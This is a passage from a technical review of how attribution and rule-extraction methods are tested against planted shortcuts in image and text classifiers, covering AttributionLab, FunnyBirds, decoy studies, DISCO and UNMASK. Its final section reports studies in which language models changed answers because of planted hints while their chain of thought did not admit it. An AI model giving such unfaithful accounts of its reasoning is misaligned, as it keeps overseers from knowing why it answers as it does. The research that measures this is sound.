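Researchers still make the stronger assumption. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests heatmap methods on filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The colour, size, angle and position of each shape are random. The paper says it is reasonable to assume that the regions the model uses match the planted shapes. The model plausibly ignores the scenery, which is unlikely to help much. But it might tell a triangle from a square by one corner, and a heatmap that faithfully highlighted only that corner would match the full shape poorly.

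### Setting the weights by hand

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues choose every weight of the network themselves instead of training it, so they know exactly what it computes. The network receives an image with patches of several colours on a dark background and has to name the colour that covers the most pixels.

It is built from ReLU units, a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Zhang and colleagues first build a unit that checks whether a whole number *x* is greater than *i*:

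$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

The check $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one check from another can test for a single number. For example, $I_{>4}(x) - I_{>5}(x)$ is 1 when *x* is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. A colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network runs three of these tests on each pixel, adds the results and subtracts 2. The total is 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour.

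All pixels in a patch therefore matter equally. Pixels of the winning colour count for the answer and pixels of other colours count against it, so the answer key also includes the direction of each pixel's influence.

Zhang and colleagues can also choose how the network responds to colours that aren't part of the design. One version ignores them. In the other, they activate extra units with random connections, which imitates the erratic behaviour of trained networks on images unlike their training data.

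They used the two versions to check the deletion tests that researchers use on ordinary models. They ranked attribution methods against the known answer and again by a deletion test. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 for the network that ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.47 for the one that reacted to them. For a similar test that inserts pixels, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.02. This supports the suspicion that such tests partly measure a model's reaction to strange images, which would be hard to show so directly without a known decision basis.

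The drawback is that the network has never learned anything. It counts coloured pixels, whereas a trained network may combine many overlapping cues. Bastings and colleagues criticise hand-built networks in general because findings from them may not hold for real datasets, even though one can be certain which features the networks use. Zhang and colleagues present AttributionLab as a sanity check, reasoning that a method that fails in such a simple setting may also be unreliable in a complicated one. Passing the check is much weaker evidence for a method than failing it is against one.

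### Measuring importance by removing parts

Another way to answer the objection is to train the network normally, but on artificial images whose parts researchers can remove. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen from 2,592 possibilities. To find out how much the beak matters to a network, the researchers render the same scene without the beak and record how far the score for the species falls.

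The answer key then comes from the network's behaviour and not from the design of the data. If a network ignores the tail, removing the tail changes nothing, and its measured importance is zero. Two further steps keep the removal from confusing the network:

- The computer draws whatever was behind the missing part, so there is no grey patch or hole in the picture.
- The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of those species count as correct.

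Hesse and colleagues also check whether background objects affect a network's output. They remove the objects one at a time and count how many removals lower the score for the correct species by less than 5%. The dogs-and-birds experiment lacked this kind of check.

Removing one part at a time can miss redundant parts, as it can on ordinary data. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their single-part measure assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks may not do.

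For another measure, they work out which sets of parts are sufficient to identify each species and compare the explanation with the closest matching set. This allows for redundant parts but brings back the original problem. If the wings alone were sufficient, and so were the beak and tail together, an explanation that named the wings would get a perfect score even if the network used the beak and tail.

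In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, sequences of numbers that trace their outlines, and tables. They point out that the network doesn't have to be good at its task. Their outline classifier had a mediocre F1 score of 0.63 (F1 combines precision and recall), but one can still measure how its output changes when a bird loses its wings. Zhou's and Bastings's tests, by contrast, need a model that has learned the decoy almost perfectly.

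The choice of what to remove can favour some methods over others. In the tables, each of three features has a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's importance as the change in output when its value drops by one step. This keeps every altered row within the range of the training data. But a gradient measures almost exactly this effect of a very small change, so the gradient method's nearly perfect result on the tables is not surprising. A feature with a large overall effect could also get zero importance if the output were flat around its current value.

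These experiments are more realistic than AttributionLab because the networks learn from examples. They are still far from ordinary practice, since few developers can redraw their data without a chosen part or train their model on incomplete examples. Hesse and colleagues tried adding real backgrounds and textured birds, and report that their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend using such benchmarks to supplement tests in real applications.

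The birds have no planted shortcut, but researchers can apply the same measurement to a decoy in natural photographs. When they add a tag to a photograph, they still have the original, so they can compare the network's outputs for the two without inventing a replacement for the tag. If the training data included both tagged and untagged photographs, neither version is unlike the images the network was trained on. The spurious score is a coarse form of this comparison. Recording the full change in output would also reveal a tag that influences the network without changing its answer. The importance of everything else in the photograph, such as a dog's ears, remains unknown because researchers have no matching photograph without it.

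## How attribution methods score on decoys

Once researchers have verified that a model relies on a decoy, they can run an attribution method and check whether the decoy gets the highest scores. The method scores every pixel or word, so researchers need a rule for turning those scores into a grade for the method, and three rules are common.

**Share of attribution** adds up the scores on the decoy, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divides by the total for the whole input. If $s_i$ is the score of feature *i*, *D* is the number of features and *F* is the set of features in the decoy, then

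$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

**Precision at *k*** is the fraction of the *k* highest-ranked tokens that belong to the decoy, where *k* is the number of tokens in the decoy.

**Mean rank** is how far down the ranking one has to read to find all of the decoy's tokens, averaged over the test examples, so lower is better.

Suppose a review of 22 tokens contains an ordered-pair decoy, and a method ranks the decoy's two tokens 1st and 9th. One of the top two tokens belongs to the decoy, so precision is 0.5. A reader has to go down to ninth place to see both, so the rank is 9. If the decoy's tokens score 3 and 0.5 and all 22 scores add up to 10, the decoy's share of attribution is 35%. A method that ranked the two tokens 3rd and 4th would have worse precision (0) but a better rank (4).

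Each measure also has its own chance level. A random ranking of these 22 tokens would have an average precision of 0.09 and an average rank of about 15. For the share of attribution, the chance level is the fraction of the input that the decoy occupies.

### Watermarks, blurs and bright lines

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues tested five attribution methods on bird classifiers: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. They scored only the 70 of their 100 classifiers that had clearly adopted one of the five artefacts, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the region that artefact could have changed.

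No method did this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. By these averages, a pixel inside the region got about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it, which should have got almost none.

SHAP's success also depended strongly on the kind of decoy, and watermarks gave the clearest results in three follow-up tests:

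- As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the decoy, so the decoy's share should rise too. SHAP showed this most consistently for watermarks. For other combinations of method and decoy the trend was weak or noisy.
- In 100 further networks, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the decoy was. SHAP gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type, and no other combination showed a consistent trend. This is unhelpful for an auditor, who most needs a method for the faint artefacts.
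- In another 120 networks, they made the birds themselves increasingly useful for predicting the label. SHAP's share for the watermark fell, as it should, but its share for other decoys did not clearly follow.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a similar test on chest X-rays. Their networks learned to detect an enlarged heart from images with one of three decoys: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. They added the decoy to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images, then measured what fraction of the decoy's pixels were among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. To be sure that the decoy mattered in each test image, they used only images where adding it changed the network's diagnosis.

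SHAP did extremely well on the tags but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to SHAP scoring whole patches of neighbouring pixels, since one patch can easily cover a small tag. Attri-Net, a classifier that first builds a map of the evidence for each disease and then bases its diagnosis on that map, had the best overall results. Only its maps showed the bright lines in a way that people could readily interpret.

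The score is the share of a decoy's pixels that rank in the image's top 10% by attribution, which makes large decoys look harder to find than small ones. A decoy covering 20% of the image can't score above 0.5, because at most half of its pixels can be in the top 10%.

Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an ordinary trained network, while Zhou and colleagues find it hard to trust outside an experiment, even though their results are similar. In both papers, SHAP was the best of the methods applied to a finished network, but it worked much better for some decoys than for others.

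Some newer methods track a network's growing reliance on a decoy, at least when the decoy is easy to see. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that traces a prediction back to regions of the training images. The test used small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, with a patch that led networks to mistake ships for dogs. As the patch became more common in the training data, it contained a growing share of the 10% of pixels the method ranked highest.

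A classifier that uses both an image and text can learn a shortcut from either. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method that measures how much each contributed to an answer, then looks for the responsible content within the input. In one experiment, a marker planted in pictures of digits raised the image's average share of the attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. By checking for unusual shares, the method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. The test groups were small, with at most 15 inputs each.

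### When the cue is something missing

For the negative images in the bird experiment, the only cue was the absence of a decoy. Zhou and colleagues found that the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

They suggest two reasons. First, a network probably checks for the watermark and outputs "negative" by default if the watermark is absent, so no part of a negative image triggers the answer. Second, methods like LIME can hide an existing watermark but are unlikely to add one. If a diagnostic network classifies patients as healthy because their X-rays lack a hospital's tag, the heatmap for a healthy patient may therefore be misleading.

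Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar asymmetry inside GPT-2, a small language model. They applied attribution methods to the model's internal features rather than to words. A second network had extracted these features from the model's activations. They used pairs of texts that differed by a known change in sentiment. The methods located the sentiment signal with an AUC of 0.792 when the researchers had inserted it, but with an AUC of 0.520, barely better than guessing, when they had deleted it.

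### Attention and rationales

For text, Zhou and colleagues used 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label. A network with an attention layer learned this rule and was more than 97% accurate. Yet it put only 8.6% of its attention on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Someone reading the attention weights as importance scores would have had almost no sign that the articles were decisive.

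The network may still have relied on the articles even if it gave them little attention weight. Attention weights apply to internal states, which the network builds by reading the review in both directions. The state at a neighbouring word can carry information about an article, so the network can use the article without attending to its position.

Zhou and colleagues also made two harder datasets, in which the articles in one half of each review revealed the label and those in the other half were uninformative. They trained 11 networks on each dataset. When the decisive articles were in the first half, they got 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Only one network attended almost exclusively to the decisive articles. When the decisive articles were in the second half, they got 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones got about 12.6%.

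Rationale models, which predict the label only from words they have selected, did much better at first. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions, setting each to select between 7% and 15% of the words. All but one of the models selected articles almost perfectly. The exception tended to select the first few words of the review, but still included some articles.

On the harder datasets, the models still chose almost only articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed decisive ones. The version trained by reinforcement learning made this mistake more often. A single decisive article is enough to predict the label, so the part of the model that makes the prediction could ignore the rest. Someone reading the rationale could not tell which articles it had ignored, and might conclude that all of them mattered.

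### Nine text decoys and two kinds of network

Bastings and colleagues compared four methods on their three decoys in three datasets, for both BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still singled out this protocol as important because it provides a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on. The results for full film reviews, the longest texts, show how much the outcome can vary:

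| Precision on full film reviews | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
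| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, the gradient method was clearly the best. Its precision was 0.99 or higher on seven of the nine tasks, and 0.87 and 0.96 on the two shown in the table. For the LSTM, it scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on all six tasks with two-token decoys. A method that always found one of the two tokens and missed the other would score 0.5.

Methods that scored well on single-token decoys did not always score well on two-token ones. For the LSTM, gradient times input scored perfectly on the single-token decoy in every dataset but only 0.35 on the token-in-context decoy in full film reviews, so a test with only single-token decoys would have missed this weakness.

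"L2" in the table is the method used to reduce a word's gradient, which is a list of numbers, to one score. The choice of method turned out to matter a great deal. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another option is to average the entries, which lets positive and negative ones cancel. Suppose the gradient for a decoy word is (3, −3, 2, −2) and the gradient for an unimportant word is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The decoy ranks first by L2 norm (about 5.1 versus 1) but second by average (0 versus 0.5).

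Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted single-token decoys in film-review sentences and found that their methods ranked the decoy first only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to averaging the entries of each token's vector to get its score. On such a decoy, they got a precision of 0.99 for BERT with the L2 norm, and 0.41 to 0.43 with the average.

The averaging therefore explains most of the gap, but not the part between about 0.42 and 0.12. Some other difference between the two experiments, perhaps in the decoys or the training, must explain the rest.

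### Settings that change the result

Integrated gradients depends heavily on its baseline, the input used to represent missing information. For BERT and the single-token decoy in full film reviews, Bastings and colleagues got a precision of 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens. Calculating the gradient at 1,000 points between the baseline and the actual input, instead of 100, made little difference.

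The baseline matters for images too. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tested ten methods on a network that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". They treated the object in the question as the correct explanation, without planting a decoy, and measured that object's share of the attribution. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when the baseline was the average colour of the images, but 0.27 when it was black, the usual choice. The scenes have a grey background, so every background pixel differs from a black baseline and can receive attribution.

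Even a baseline that looks almost right can cause errors. Zhang and colleagues built a network by hand for images whose background has a value of 20 for red, green and blue, which is hard to tell from black by eye. Integrated gradients was much more precise with the true background as its baseline than with black. The researchers had set the network's weights themselves, so they could rule out that it was using the background.

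LIME has a similar weakness, since the user has to divide the image into patches before LIME can score them. Zhang and colleagues divided images with two standard programs and got noticeably different results from the same network. With text, LIME's results depend on the number of masked copies. When Bastings and colleagues tested BERT on full film reviews with the ordered-pair shortcut, using 3,000 copies instead of 100 raised LIME's precision from 0.44 to 0.71.

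Arras and colleagues used the answer key to choose the best settings for each method, so the reported scores are close to the best each method could do. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut has no answer key, so they can't choose settings this way.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored highest on the benchmark, at 0.85. LRP passes the network's output back layer by layer, dividing it among the units in proportion to their contributions. Samek also helped develop LRP, according to the benchmark announcement from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. The settings for all ten methods, not just LRP, were chosen with the answer key, but an independent test would be more convincing.

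### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

A heatmap can highlight the decoy for reasons that have little to do with the network. Arras and colleagues praised Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that passes only positive signals backwards. It scored 0.58, compared with 0.49 for the plain gradient. But when Sun and colleagues applied it to X-rays, it highlighted the decoy about as much for networks trained without the decoy as for networks that relied on it.

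The two results are compatible. Arras and colleagues tested only a network that used the object in question, so a method that tends to highlight conspicuous objects could do fairly well. Sun and colleagues also tested networks that had no reason to use the decoy, and the problem appeared there.

The XAI-TRIS benchmark (Clark et al., 2023) compared 16 attribution methods with four ways of making a heatmap without the network: two edge-detection filters, random noise, and the image itself. The networks had to tell T-shaped blocks from L-shaped ones on different backgrounds. Many popular methods were often not significantly better than the random and edge-detection heatmaps. When the blocks could appear anywhere and at any rotation, and the background was smooth, blotchy noise, a simple edge filter did better than nearly all the methods.

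The attribution methods' low scores come partly from how the benchmark defines a correct explanation, which counts only pixels belonging to the blocks. On a blotchy background, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the pixels around a block can serve as suppressor variables, and a method that faithfully highlighted them would lose points. An edge filter avoids this penalty because the blocks have the sharpest edges in a blurry picture. The comparison shows that the methods are poor at locating the blocks, but not that they describe the network worse than an edge filter does.

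### Why the rankings reverse

No method tested in several of these studies did well in all of them. The failures were more consistent across studies. Methods that do well on one decoy often do badly on another, and changing a setting can matter as much as changing the method. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps, was one of the two worst methods in Arras and colleagues' study and also did poorly in Sun and colleagues' study.

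The rankings themselves often contradict each other. The most recent example comes from Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who tested nine methods in 2026 on networks whose correct explanations they had measured by removing or changing parts of the input. They report how much each explanation overlaps with the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Overlap with the correct explanation | Bird silhouettes | Outlines as number sequences | Tables |
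|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP (windows) | not tested | 0.42 | not tested |
| T-SHAP (regions) | not tested | 0.39 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |

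KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, beat LIME on silhouettes and tables but failed completely on sequences. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest it failed because it treated each step in a sequence as a separate feature, and sequences had up to 1,251 steps. The gradient scored almost perfectly on tables, in large part because the answer key favours it.

Such reversals could come from the decoy, the model or the measure. Two papers usually differ in all three, but some of the experiments change one and hold the others fixed.

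LIME's rank depends on the measure. On the silhouettes, it had the lowest overlap of the six methods tested. But when Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored the same heatmaps by whether the relevant pixels outranked randomly chosen ones, LIME came first with 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50, no better than chance. LIME's patches separate the bird from the background, which is enough to score well on the second measure, but they distribute importance poorly among the bird's parts. The differences in overlap between methods are also small compared with the variation between images (the standard deviation for the gradient was about 0.43).

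A method's score also depends on whether the measure takes signs into account. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSHAP, another version of SHAP, located the pixels that their hand-built network used well, but often confused evidence for the answer with evidence against it. DeepSHAP would still do well on the share of attribution, which ignores signs.

The clearest evidence that a method's score depends on the model comes from the text decoys. With the same decoy, dataset and measure, the gradient method beat gradient times input on all nine BERT tasks and lost to it on seven of the nine LSTM tasks. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because BERT has residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. They did not test this explanation, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to result from chance variation in training.

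The evidence on the decoy is weaker. For the LSTM and full film reviews, the gradient method scored higher than gradient times input on the token in context (0.50 against 0.35) but lower on the ordered pair (0.52 against 0.81). Each figure comes from a single trained model, and results can vary considerably between training runs, as they did across Zhou and colleagues' 11 attention networks.

The gap between methods' scores also depends on the size of the target. Arras and colleagues found that LRP led the plain gradient by 0.36 across all questions, but by only 0.09 when the object in question covered more than 1,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels. A benchmark with large targets would therefore have made the two methods look almost equally good. The choice of method is likely to matter most for small marks such as hospital tags.

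## Testing methods that state the rule in words

An attribution method can find every word of a decoy without revealing the rule. With the ordered-pair decoy, for example, a perfect attribution method would rank tokens A and B highest in both negative and positive reviews. Someone reading the scores would learn that the two tokens matter, but not that their order determines the label.

Some methods instead output a rule of the form "this pattern leads to this label". Developers can act on a rule more easily, because they can search the data for the pattern and check what the model does with it. But rules are harder to score, because researchers have to define what counts as a match. Suppose they plant the phrase "this review is crawled" in positive reviews, and a method reports that "review is crawled" leads to a positive label. The two rules apply to practically the same reviews, but researchers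 who required an exact match would count the planted rule as missed. The method might also report "this review is" and "is crawled" as separate rules, so that counting rules would overstate the number of shortcuts the model learned.

### Searching the training data for phrases

In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) describe a method that extracts rules from text classifiers with two possible labels. They illustrate it with a training set in which every review of a book is positive and every review of a film is negative. A model trained on these reviews might call "this book is badly written" positive. DISCO would look for the rule in three steps:

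1. List the word sequences that occur often in the training data, such as "this book".
2. Keep the sequences that are strongly associated with one of the model's predictions.
3. Put each remaining sequence into neutral contexts, such as "was played in the cinema" or "is on the table". If the model still mostly predicts "positive", report the rule "this book" → positive.

The second step uses a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information. For a sequence *s* and a predicted label *y*, it is

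$$\text{NPMI}(s; y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}}{-\log P(s, y)}$$

A score of 0 means that the sequence and the prediction are independent, and 1 means that they always occur together. Suppose half of a model's predictions are positive, and "this book" occurs in 10% of the reviews, and the model calls every review containing it positive. The score is log 2 / −log 0.1, or about 0.30. If the phrase occurred in only 1% of the reviews, the score would be 0.15, even though the phrase would predict a positive label just as reliably. A fixed cut-off therefore tends to remove rare shortcuts.

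The third step is an intervention, but rules can pass it easily. A context counts as neutral if the model is nearly undecided about it, and a rule passes if the average prediction for its label exceeds 0.7. A phrase with modest influence could pass and still make no difference in a review with a clear opinion. Many of the test inputs are also garbled. To check the rule "in its" → positive, DISCO used a text beginning "with rare birds in its with the shipping news before it". Zhang, Setty and colleagues acknowledge that their neutral contexts may differ from the training data.

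The third step removed far more rules on some datasets than on others. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with true and false answers, it removed 3 of 130 candidate rules. On SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it removed 50 of 67.

### How many decoys DISCO recovered

To test whether DISCO finds known shortcuts, Zhang, Setty and colleagues planted phrases at the start of training texts. Some phrases were readable, such as "this review is crawled" for positive reviews, and others were strings of unrelated words. In MultiRC, one pair of phrases was "one two three four" for true and "ten nine eight seven" for false.

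The tests used four settings, combining a coverage of 20% or 80% with a label bias of 60% or 90%. Idahl and colleagues call label bias "productivity". The tests measured the retention rate, which is the fraction of planted decoys that DISCO recovers. A decoy counts as recovered if the output contains a rule linking it to the correct label.

DISCO recovered all the decoys on MultiRC. When decoys had high coverage and high bias, it also did well on long film reviews and on documents about climate change, but less well on SST-2. High bias helped more than high coverage, which DISCO's second step may partly explain. In a balanced dataset, if the model's predictions matched the labels, a decoy with 20% coverage and 90% bias would have an NPMI of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for one with 80% coverage and 60% bias.

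But the model may also have had no reason to learn the low-bias decoys. A classifier that gets 90% of reviews right from their text would do worse if it followed a phrase that is right only 60% of the time. If the model ignores such a decoy, DISCO is correct not to report it. The omission still lowers the retention rate, because the rate is calculated from the number of decoys planted, not the number adopted. If a model adopts four of eight decoys and a method reports only those four, the method's retention rate is 50%, although its recall of the adopted decoys is 100%.

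Interpreting the retention rate therefore requires independent evidence that the models learned the decoys, and this evidence is the weakest part of the experiment. Zhang, Setty and colleagues say they measured DISCO's faithfulness to show that the models had learned them. This is circular, because it uses the method under test to establish the ground truth for that test.

The paper's other evidence is the models' performance on test data without decoys, which it reports inconsistently. The abstract reports that the planted shortcuts caused an 18.8% regression in performance, but according to the results section, adding decoys had "minimal effect on test performance". Perhaps the larger figure comes from a single setting. A minimal effect would not rule out adoption of the shortcuts, as the invented-token experiments showed, but it would not be evidence for it either.

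The circularity matters less for the decoys that DISCO found, because they passed the third step: the model favoured the expected label when the phrase appeared in neutral contexts. For a decoy that DISCO missed on SST-2, nobody can tell whether the method failed or the model had ignored the decoy. The researchers could easily have settled this by adding each decoy to ordinary test reviews and counting how many predictions changed.

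The decoys also suited DISCO, because they were unbroken phrases, which is what it searched for. The method could in principle handle gaps, but all the experiments used consecutive words, so these runs would have missed an ordered pair of tokens 50 words apart.

### Why decoys measure only recall

A perfect retention rate doesn't show whether the other rules in the output are correct. DISCO extracted 127 rules from a BERT model trained on MultiRC without decoys. One of them links a question mark in the question and the phrase "of the world trade center" in the text to the answer "false". Nobody planted this rule, so it could be a shortcut the model learned or a mistake by DISCO, and an answer key that lists only decoys can't show which.

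Even a useless method can score well on retention. The first step found 547 frequent sequences in MultiRC. A program that reported all of them, each with both labels, would recover any decoy common enough to be on the list, but most of its output would be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues' bird experiments avoided this problem by using random labels, so any highlighting outside the decoy's region was a mistake. The DISCO experiments added decoys to data with real labels, from which a model can learn many other rules, good and bad.

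Researchers could catch some false alarms by planting a decoy phrase equally often with both labels. The model would have no reason to use the phrase, so any rule containing it would probably be an error. This test would be too easy for DISCO, because its second step removes sequences that don't correlate with the model's predictions. A harder test would use phrases that correlate with the predictions but that the model ignores, and researchers would have to verify for each phrase that the model does ignore it.

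Zhang, Setty and colleagues instead asked four machine-learning developers to judge unplanted rules from ordinary models. The developers decided whether each rule was a "wrong reason", meaning incomprehensible or implausible for the task. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The developers agreed completely on MultiRC, but on SST-2, kappa for rules from an LSTM was −0.041, slightly below chance.

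The low agreement came mainly from very short rules such as "n't" → negative. People could easily disagree about this one, because negation often appears in complaints but also in praise such as "you won't regret it". Even complete agreement would only show how plausible the rules are, not whether they are faithful to the model.

### Testing rules without planting any

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a method for finding and checking rules that they tested on ordinary datasets, without planting a shortcut. Their main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither (the "neutral" label). UNMASK has four main steps:

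1. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. A program runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label, provided the association also holds in a separate part of the data.
3. The program looks at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the classifier still chooses the associated label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the last step.
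4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the answer. The method confirms the pattern if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the effect is statistically significant.

Writing patterns as code makes it easier to tell whether two differently worded rules match, because both can be run on the same data and compared by the examples they pick out. UNMASK uses this comparison to merge duplicates. On MNLI, the first two steps reduced 625 suggestions to 10 patterns. The last two steps confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining.

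The duplicates did not all disappear, though. Three of the confirmed patterns are versions of the same idea: the sentences share more than two words, more than half their words, or more than 40% of their combined vocabulary. Grouping the patterns by what they look for gives a different picture:

| What the pattern looks for | Associated label | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa | Average drop for BERT (points) |
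|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared by both sentences | Follows | 3 | 3 | 11 to 15 |
| Negations and words like "always" | Contradicts | 5 | 2 | 7 to 10 |
| A much longer second sentence | Neutral | 1 | 1 | 11 |

BERT and RoBERTa both rely on all three groups, so the counts of nine shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa overstate how much the models differ. They differ only in rarer combinations involving negation. Ravuru and Srivastava note that each measured drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes, because the edits remove several patterns at once when they occur together.

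The tenth pattern combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest association with a label, yet it failed the test on both models. A model need not use a strong correlation, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude, but this result is weak evidence for that. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the patterns that UNMASK confirmed. The pattern failed because there were only 27 edited examples, which by the researchers' estimate gave the test about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

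The edits can lower the average probability even when the model uses no shortcut, because some of them change the correct answer. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted edits for MNLI and found that 5 had done so on a strict reading, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changed the answer, the average probability could fall by up to 10 points for this reason alone. This can't explain all of the drops, since RoBERTa barely reacted to the edits for three of the patterns that BERT used. But it makes the smaller drops of 7 or 8 points less convincing as evidence of a shortcut.

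In sentiment classification, UNMASK tested five patterns on SST-2 and eight on longer film reviews, and confirmed none of them. Removing the patterns changed the probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result, because the patterns were lists of words like "excellent" and "terrible", which are real evidence of sentiment. The edits had to preserve the review's opinion, so the classifier could still detect it from the remaining words.

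The classifiers may still have had shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues modelled their decoys on a real shortcut, ratings such as "3 out of 10", but none of the ten patterns that UNMASK selected for the longer reviews concerned such ratings. The final check can only reject bad suggestions, so it cannot detect a shortcut that was never suggested.

An edit can show that a model depends on a pattern, but deciding whether that pattern is a shortcut requires knowledge of the task. In a third dataset, made up of toxic and non-toxic comments, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing it lowered one BERT model's predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. But insults are real evidence of toxicity, just as "terrible" is real evidence of a bad review, so the drop does not show that the model learned a shortcut.

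Ravuru and Srivastava had no decoys, so they checked UNMASK against biases that were already known. They chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which biases each model exploits on MNLI, and they call these findings a "near-ground-truth reference". UNMASK rediscovered the best-known of these biases, word overlap and negation. On the toxic comments, its patterns also covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had labelled, missing "male" and "female".

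These are real shortcuts that models learned from ordinary data, which makes the check more realistic than one with "ten nine eight seven". But it still measures only recall, and only for shortcuts well known enough to be on the list. Researchers had been writing about word overlap and negation in this kind of data since 2018, so GPT-4o's training data may well have included descriptions of them. GPT-4o would not have that advantage with a new dataset.

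### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Many write a chain of thought, a text that works towards the answer step by step. If a shortcut influenced the answer, one might hope to find it mentioned there.

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought reveals the basis for its answer by planting a hint in the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The hint works like a decoy placed in the question instead of the training data, and researchers verify its influence separately for each answer.

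That verification is imperfect because a model that randomly changes its answer to a four-option question will land on the hinted option a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early version in which reordering the answer options often led GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to choose the favoured option, but their explanations never mentioned the order. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) extended the test to six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Chen and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

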